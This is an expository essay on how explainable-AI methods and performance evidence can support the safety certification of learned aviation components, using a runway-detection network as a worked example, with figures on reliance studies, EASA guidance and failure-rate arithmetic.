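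Recent work on language models fits the same pattern. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that giving sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12 per cent. Sources, like the maze's walls, give people something outside the model to check.

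### The evidence up to 2026

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles, is the most useful recent summary. It measures effects as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is ten percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a gain of five points.

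| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

On that scale, AI and explanation together add about five points, of which the explanation contributes less than one. The explanation's added benefit was also smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05, which was not significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

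*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight (15.7 per cent) of the studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy unaided, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons all went through the conditions in that order, so practice may have contributed to both gains.

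The newer evidence therefore mostly confirms the earlier experiments. It rules out a large average benefit from explanations, at least on the kinds of task researchers have tried. But Haag's measure is the share of all decisions that were right, so it can hide a difference that is crucial for a safety case. An effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they improve decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong, as on Bansal's beer reviews.

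### What the public and aviation professionals want

Passengers and patients never see most explanations, but their attitudes influence what regulators ask for. NatCen reports that 61 per cent of British adults would be more comfortable with AI if they could get information on how it makes decisions, and 65 per cent if they could appeal to a human. The British public put explainability first when asked to choose between it and accuracy. Psychologists, however, have also found that people value interpretability but prefer accuracy when they can't have both.

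How useful an explanation is to someone seems to depend on the stakes and on whether they can act on it. A borrower refused a loan because of a debt can pay it off and apply again, but a passenger can do nothing with a heat map of the runway and has more reason to want proof that the landing system works.

In aviation, 171 of the 231 respondents to an EASA survey (74 per cent) rejected at least one AI scenario, according to the body of *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025). The report's executive summary gives the share as "two thirds". CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* wrongly states 66.7 per cent, which is probably that phrase converted to a decimal.

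Both figures come from aviation professionals with some connection to AI, not from the public. They answered an open online survey that closed in January 2024, rating eight invented scenarios from 1 to 7, and an acceptance rating of 3 or less counted as rejection. With eight scenarios, many respondents can reject at least one even if few reject each. If 16 per cent of people rejected each scenario, independently of the others, about 75 per cent would reject at least one. The average ratings were slightly above the midpoint of 4, at 4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust. Sampson (2025) gave the same data a much more positive headline, *Aviation industry cautiously optimistic about AI, finds EASA survey*.

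Respondents in Berlenga gave reasons for rejecting scenarios, and the issues it lists first for attention are the systems' performance, the definition of their operational domains, operational safeguards and mistrust of AI. Respondents also expected systems to be explainable, to be reliable and to perform to standard. Berlenga didn't ask them to choose between explanations and proof of performance.

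### When explanations conflict

Conflicting explanations can reduce trust in a system, and sometimes they should. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people take inconsistencies in a model's explanation as a sign that its answer is unreliable. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, one participant said the AI seemed less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence. Both reactions are sensible, because a contradiction in an argument is a reason to doubt its conclusion.

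Two feature attributions can differ and both be correct. A pilot who lost confidence after seeing them would be reacting to the choice of explanation method, and one who didn't might go with whichever matched their intuition. The applicant should therefore choose one method before the system reaches the cockpit, but still show the assessor the conflicting results, since hiding them would preserve trust in the system that may be unwarranted.

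### Whether an explanation should raise trust

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, 2023) describes the evidence that explanations build trust as mixed or inconclusive, though developers often assume that they do. Higher trust would be a poor target even if the evidence were solid. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of people who saw expert-written explanations rated the AI's help as useful, against 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but their accuracy was not significantly better. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants had to think before accepting an AI's answer and did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. One participant in *Show me the evidence* said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", and lower trust in that study went with more checking of the underlying evidence.

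Under-reliance also does harm. A clinician who ignores the AI in the worked example gives up seven correct diagnoses in every hundred. Participants in the study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues would, on average, have made better estimates by following the model. If pilots switch off a good warning system, somebody needs to persuade them to use it.

A system's track record is a better way to persuade people to rely on it than an explanation. A clinician who learns that the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100 has a reason to follow it more, and that reason weakens if the figure drops to 60. A polished heat map can look just as convincing on the less accurate system. Trust that results from good performance is welcome, but a developer who designs explanations to increase trust has an incentive to make them persuasive whether or not the output is right. *From model failure to system harm*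 proposes a better target, which is for users to rely on the system as much as its actual reliability justifies, under a realistic workload and with realistic errors.

An applicant can test for this by running the trial twice, once with the finished system and once with a version deliberately made worse. If the explanation makes pilots follow both versions more, it is merely persuading them. It passes if pilots accept fewer wrong recommendations with the explanation than without it, and still accept the right ones. The trial doesn't need a huge number of pilots. If 60 pilots in a simulator each face one recommendation to divert to a closed runway, and all 60 overrule it, the applicant can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 20 similar pilots would accept that mistake.

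## Deciding what weight explanations can bear in certification

The assessor of a landing system might receive a large file of evidence, including results from a simulator trial with 60 pilots, other test results, heat maps, a list of internal features and a report on how often the heat maps passed a deletion test. Engineers use this evidence to support an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

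### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the network finds the runway to within two pixels". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

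When explanations are used as evidence, the weak part is usually the argument that links them to the claim. Suppose 500 heat maps that highlight the runway are offered as evidence that the network uses the runway to place its keypoints. This argument depends on the assumption that the highlighted pixels are the ones the network uses. That assumption is a claim about faithfulness and needs its own evidence. If the file doesn't state the assumption, the assessor can't tell whether anyone checked it.

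Each extra claim also lowers confidence in the conclusion. Suppose the conclusion holds only if the heat maps are faithful, the 500 images are typical of real approaches, and the certified network is the one the engineers explained. If assessors are 90 per cent sure of each, their confidence in the conclusion could be only 70 per cent, because the three 10 per cent doubts may add up.

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) is a widely used guide to building this kind of case for a learned component. It has six stages, and each comes with a ready-made argument for the engineer to fill in:

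1. Define the component's role and the system safety requirements it has to support.
2. Turn these into requirements for the model, such as a maximum keypoint error that must hold in haze as well as in clear air.
3. Justify the data.
4. Justify the choice of model and the way the engineers trained it.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements once it is connected to the real camera and the rest of the aircraft.

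AMLAS starts from requirements that somebody has already derived for the whole system, so it can't repair a safety assessment that overlooked a hazard.

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument for one part of such a case. The main claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable for its context, which the engineer supports by arguing that the explanation method and format are right for the time, the setting and the audience. For example, a heat map might suit an investigator who has a month to study it but be useless to a pilot on final approach.

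The pattern is useful because it makes the engineer say who needs the explanation and why. Evidence of faithfulness belongs under the claim that the method is right, where an assessor should look for it. However, a model can be sufficiently interpretable and still be dangerous. If the explanations clearly and correctly show that a network relies on a map provider's watermark, the safety case fails even though the interpretability claim is met.

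### The W-shaped process

In aviation, much of the evidence will come from a development process that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight software company, worked out in 2020. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests going up the right. The new process keeps the top of the V and adds two strokes in the middle for data and training, making it a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. The right-hand column applies them to the runway network.

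| Step | For the runway network |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Set the permitted keypoint error and the operational design domain |
| Data management | Collect and label images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | Choose the architecture, the loss function and the measures of success |
| Model training | Train candidates and compare them on the validation set |
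| Learning process verification | Measure the chosen network on the test set |
| Model implementation | Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer |
| Inference model verification | Check that the converted network still performs as well |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data and tests were adequate |
| Requirements verification | Test the complete system against its requirements |

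The process is iterative, but EASA warns that if engineers change the data or the training after seeing the test results, they may need a new test set. Otherwise they would gradually fit the network to the old one.

Explanations have a supporting role in certification. EASA has applicants consider how explainable a model will be before they train it, and accepts that they may choose a simpler model partly because it is easier to explain. It also expects explanations to reinforce the independent verification step, which aims to build confidence that the network has no unintended behaviour.

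EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a guaranteed limit on how much worse the network could do in service than in development. One classical bound on this gap is

√((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n)

where n is the number of training images, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures how many different patterns this type of model can fit. Suppose d is a million, which is modest for a deep network, and the applicant has 100 million images. With δ at 5 per cent, the formula gives 0.23. A network that was wrong on 1 per cent of its training images might then be wrong on 24 per cent in service.

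EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. It points to bounds from a separate test set, which don't depend on model size. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard version limits the gap between the test error and the true error to about 1.2 percentage points, which is much tighter but still far larger than one in a billion.

### Explanation or proven performance

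*Explainable AI*, the 2026 paper that likens explanation to structural inspection, gives the fullest argument for explanation as a route to certification. It proposes moving from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", although its framework adds explanations to the performance tests rather than replacing them. Experts would compare explanations with known physics and watch how they change under extreme conditions, which might expose a fault before it affects the test score. They would also treat inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model is uncertain. These checks would leave a record that an auditor could follow after a failure.

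The best reason to consider explanations in certification is that a flawed model can pass a performance test. The pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have passed a test on hospital records, and an expert found the fault by reading a graph. The proposal to use inconsistent attributions as a measure of uncertainty is much weaker, because attributions can differ even on an output that the model gets right every time. *Explainable AI* acknowledges that an explanation can create a false sense of understanding, and calls for explanations to be rigorously validated.

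The opposing argument comes mostly from medicine. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that evidence that it helped justified the prescriptions. London thinks AI should meet the same standard, with careful validation for each use, and that demanding explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate tool. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They don't think current methods can reassure a doctor about an individual decision. They recommend thorough validation instead, and see explanations as more useful for finding faults in a model as a whole.

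This is a good argument where the acceptable failure rate is high enough to measure. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. A certifier of aircraft may need a much smaller number. If a system fails λ times per hour on average, the probability of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, an applicant has to bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

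T = −ln(0.05)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

One unit would take about 340,000 years to accumulate the required 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours.

Validated performance alone can't support a claim about catastrophic failure. But EASA's limit on assurance levels currently keeps learned components out of functions that would need such a claim. The usual target for failures that Level C covers is one per 100,000 flight hours.

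| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | At 3,000 hours per aircraft per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | One aircraft for a year |
| Major (Level C) | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 100 aircraft for a year |
| Catastrophic (Level A) | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 aircraft for 1,000 years |

London's position is therefore workable for the components EASA is now prepared to accept, though gathering the evidence would be expensive at Level C. Conventional software doesn't face this test because aviation guidance deliberately avoids failure probabilities for software and requires a rigorous process instead (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). Pai expects regulators to ask for both failure probabilities and a rigorous process when the software is a learned model.

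The hours also have to match the conditions the network will meet in service. A fixed network makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input, so its failure rate depends on how often difficult inputs occur. Pai defines the rate as the total probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. Suppose the runway network fails on one image in 1,000 in clear air and on one in ten in haze. It would then fail on 0.2 per cent of images at an airport with haze on 1 per cent of approaches, and on 2.1 per cent at an airport with haze on 20 per cent.

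Pai's own example is a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the detector a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign. The detector gets 12 images of each sign. If it must find the sign in at least six, a threshold invented for this illustration, it could miss the sign in 12 per cent of images and still meet the target, provided the misses are independent. But the misses may share a cause, such as glare, and if glare hides one sign in 1,000 in all 12 images, that alone makes the miss rate five times the target. An explanation that showed engineers what the missed images had in common would be very useful.

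It is much harder to see how explanations could make up the billions of missing hours at Level A. An inspector who finds a crack in a girder can put its length into a formula to calculate the load at which the girder will break. No formula converts heat maps, however many, into a failure rate. Until someone develops one, matching structural inspection remains an ambition. Explanations can help engineers choose better tests, but the numerical claim has to be based on the test results.

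### Evidence that doesn't depend on explanations

An applicant has other kinds of evidence to offer, each with gaps of its own.

Engineers can measure how well tests cover the operational design domain by listing the conditions that matter, dividing each into bands, and counting the test images in every combination. EASA's example of a visual landing system has eight main parameters: altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast. With ten bands each, there are 100 million combinations, far too many to collect images for. EASA asks applicants to cover every combination of bands for each pair of parameters, which is only 2,800 combinations. A network could pass all of these tests and still fail when a low sun, rain and a short distance occur together.

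The list may also be incomplete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) derived a more detailed domain for a collision-avoidance system than others had defined for the same use. Two competent teams can therefore define different domains for the same system, and full coverage of a coarsely defined domain means less than it appears to. For images, EASA considers it impossible to codify every background.

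A formal verification program can prove that a property holds for every input in some region, including inputs that nobody tested. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how one such program, Reluplex, proved ten properties of small collision-avoidance networks. The computation required grew exponentially with the size of the network, and a later comparison found no tool that was both complete and able to handle large problems. EASA describes current methods as limited to local evaluations. For the runway network, a program might prove that no slight change in brightness moves a keypoint by more than two pixels in one photograph. Nobody can write down the general property, because it would require a formula for what a runway looks like.

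**Runtime monitors.** If a network fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent monitor misses one failure in 10,000, an undetected failure should occur once in a billion hours. Testing could support both figures, but the applicant would need 300,000 failure-free hours for the network and 30,000 deliberately induced failures, all caught by the monitor. The calculation also depends on the monitor being independent, and one that reads the network's own internal features may be misled by the same haze. EASA suggests using a comparison with GPS to find discrepancies in the landing system, and GPS shares much less with the camera. Even so, EASA wouldn't currently accept a monitor as a way around its limit on assurance levels.

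**Fallback designs.** *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a design that does not require explaining the network. Collision-avoidance systems can use a large table that gives the right advice for each combination of positions and speeds. Engineers train a network to reproduce the table, test it on every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a smaller table. In flight, the software checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

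For horizontal manoeuvres, 40 networks reproduced 99.65 per cent of about 2.2 million entries, and the small table supplied the rest. For vertical manoeuvres, nine networks reproduced 97.77 per cent of about 36 million. The combined system is correct on every entry by construction. It would still be correct with a much worse network, but the table would have to be larger.

The guarantee covers only the entries, not the situations that fall between them. The software rounds each real situation to the nearest entry, and with 41 evenly spaced bearings, for example, the entries are nine degrees apart. An earlier design from 2021 came with a proof of agreement over continuous regions, but only for a restricted set of speeds and times.

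The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because the paper compares its simplified systems, which take 4.8 and 223 mebibytes, with a table of at least four gibibytes from a fuller system. For the simplified versions, a plain list with one byte of advice per entry would take about 2 and 35 mebibytes, less than the networks and their small tables. The design may still save memory at full scale, where the tables are far larger.

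A runway detector can't use this method, because no table lists the right answer for every possible image. It could still have a simpler fallback, such as switching to radio guidance when the camera and GPS disagree.

### One claim about the runway network

An applicant might want to claim that "the network relies on runway geometry, not on image style". This would be reassuring if true, but as worded it is nearly impossible to refute. "Relies on" doesn't specify how much, and "style" could mean anything from the colour of the grass to the grain of the camera. A testable version makes two predictions:

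- If the style changes and the geometry stays the same, no keypoint moves by more than two pixels.
- If the geometry changes and the style stays the same, every keypoint moves to within two pixels of its new correct position.

The geometry test is there because a network that returned the same four points for every image would pass the style test perfectly.

An assessor can rate each kind of evidence by what result would have counted against the claim.

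| Evidence | Result that would refute the claim | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | The decisive pixels are off the runway, and changing them moves a keypoint | Reliance on style within the runway's own pixels, such as the colour of the tarmac |
| Internal-feature scores | Removing a style feature moves a keypoint | Style features that are missing from the dictionary or labelled as content |
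| Tests with changed style or geometry | A keypoint moves when it should stay, or stays when it should move | Styles that nobody thought to test |
| Runtime checks | In service, errors appear with particular styles | Errors that the check shares with the network |

Tests with changed images deserve the most weight, because they measure what the claim predicts and don't depend on an explanation method that must itself be validated. Internal-feature scores deserve the least unless engineers also remove the features. In the landing study, an accurate network and a much less accurate one had almost the same score, and nobody had defined a failing score. Runtime checks come too late to support the first approval, but they can provide evidence from thousands of real landings.

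The tests need care too. An engineer could render the same approach in a flight simulator and in satellite imagery, with the camera in the same place. If the simulator draws the runway a few pixels wider, a good network should move its keypoints, so the engineer must measure the geometry in both images before concluding that the network is wrong.

Suppose the applicant tests 300 such pairs and nine fail. All nine are among the 40 pairs in which one picture shows a wet runway. Heat maps of the failures highlight reflections on the tarmac, and when an engineer edits the reflections out, the keypoints return to their correct positions. The failures show that the original claim is false. The applicant can retrain the network with more pictures of wet runways, or narrow the claim and the approved use to dry runways.

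The 260 dry pairs all passed, but they can't prove the narrower claim, because the applicant chose it after seeing them. If 300 new dry pairs pass, the entry in the assurance case might read:

- **Claim:** On dry runways within the operational design domain, a change of style moves a keypoint by more than two pixels in fewer than 1 per cent of images, with 95 per cent confidence.
- **Argument:** The engineers drew the pairs at random from the approved conditions and used none of them for training or for choosing the restriction.
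- **Evidence:** The test report, the measurements of geometry in each pair, and a test of the function that switches the system off on wet runways.

The heat maps helped the engineers find the reflections, but they are not evidence for this claim. They belong in the file as a record of why the approval excludes wet runways. The geometry prediction needs a similar entry with its own tests.

### Resolving a conflict between two explanations

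Suppose the applicant submits two explanations of why the network placed the left corner of a runway where it did. Integrated gradients attribute the position mainly to the white threshold markings, while occlusion attributes it mainly to a row of dark trees beside the runway. The first explanation is more plausible, but that is no reason to believe the network relied on the markings.

The assessor should first check that the two methods measure the same thing, because here they may not. If integrated gradients used a black baseline, for example, it would attribute almost none of the prediction to dark trees. The engineer should therefore rerun both methods with the same replacement for missing pixels, such as a blurred copy of the photograph, and check that both explain the same coordinate of the same corner.

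If the conflict remains, the engineer should test whether the corner moves when the trees are replaced with grass, and whether it moves when the markings are painted out. If it moves by six pixels without the trees, the network has a fault, even though the other explanation failed to show it. If neither change has an effect, the engineer should try both together, because the network may use either feature when the other is missing. Photographs of similar runways without trees would help rule out the editing itself as the cause of any effect.

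The last step is to change what the applicant claims or what the regulator approves. If the network uses trees, the claim that it relies only on runway geometry is false, so the applicant has to retrain the network or withdraw the claim. The regulator might still approve the network for a dozen named airports if tests there show that the error stays within limits in every season and after the trees are cut down.

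When no affordable test can settle which of two conflicting explanations is right, the assessor should assume the less favourable one and check whether the system would still be safe. The applicant may need only a claim that can be true under either explanation, such as "The error stays below two pixels at these 12 airports".

### After a change to the model

An assurance case describes one version of a system. EASA's current guidance excludes models that keep learning in operation, so every change should be deliberate and possible to assess. EASA lists four kinds of change and shows which objectives the applicant must revisit for each.

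| Change | Example | Repeat the explanation work (EXP-03)? |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Use at another airport | Yes |
| Application | A detector of aircraft now also has to detect drones | Yes |
| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | Yes |
| Computer on board | A different processor | No change expected |

The monitors and recordings need attention in all four cases. For a new processor, EASA also has the applicant verify that conversion hasn't altered the model's properties. Rerunning a sample of the old explanations would be an easy extra check.

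After a network is retrained, performance evidence is harder to replace than explanations. Engineers can recompute heat maps and repeat image tests overnight, but the 300,000 hours of failure-free service were accumulated with the old weights. They can recover some of that evidence by running the new network on images recorded in service, provided the system only displayed its estimates and the pilots flew by other means. If an autopilot followed the old network, a different estimate from the new one would have changed the aircraft's path, so the recorded images would not show what the camera would have seen.

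Lee and colleagues point out that when a system uses another company's large language model, the supplier may update the model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't freeze the version that the assurance case describes. A certified cockpit assistant built on such a model would need a contract that fixes the version, or a copy that the applicant controls.

### After an accident

Explanations can carry more weight in an investigation than in an approval, because an investigator already has the image that the network misread and wants to know why, while a certifier has to reach a conclusion about images that nobody has seen yet.

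Investigating an error depends on the recordings that EASA expects. The landing system in EASA's example uses colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 786 kilobytes each without compression. At ten images a second, that is 28 gigabytes per hour. Compression saves space but can remove the faint detail that caused the error, so an applicant who compresses the images should show that the network gives the same output on the stored images as on the originals. The archive must also contain the exact weights and software used on the flight.

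An investigator who can reproduce the error on a computer can experiment with it. If a heat map highlights a strip of wet concrete beside the runway, the investigator can replace the strip with dry concrete in the image and run the network again. If the estimated position returns to the runway, the wet strip was part of the cause. Someone then has to find out how many other airports have wet concrete beside the runway, which takes a survey and new tests.

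*Explainable AI* also discusses who should pay when an AI system fails. According to EASA, an official safety investigation aims to prevent future accidents, not to establish individual responsibility. For that purpose, the most valuable result is one that changes the approval. The wet-strip experiment gives the regulator a specific condition to exclude from the approval until the applicant has retrained the network and repeated the tests.
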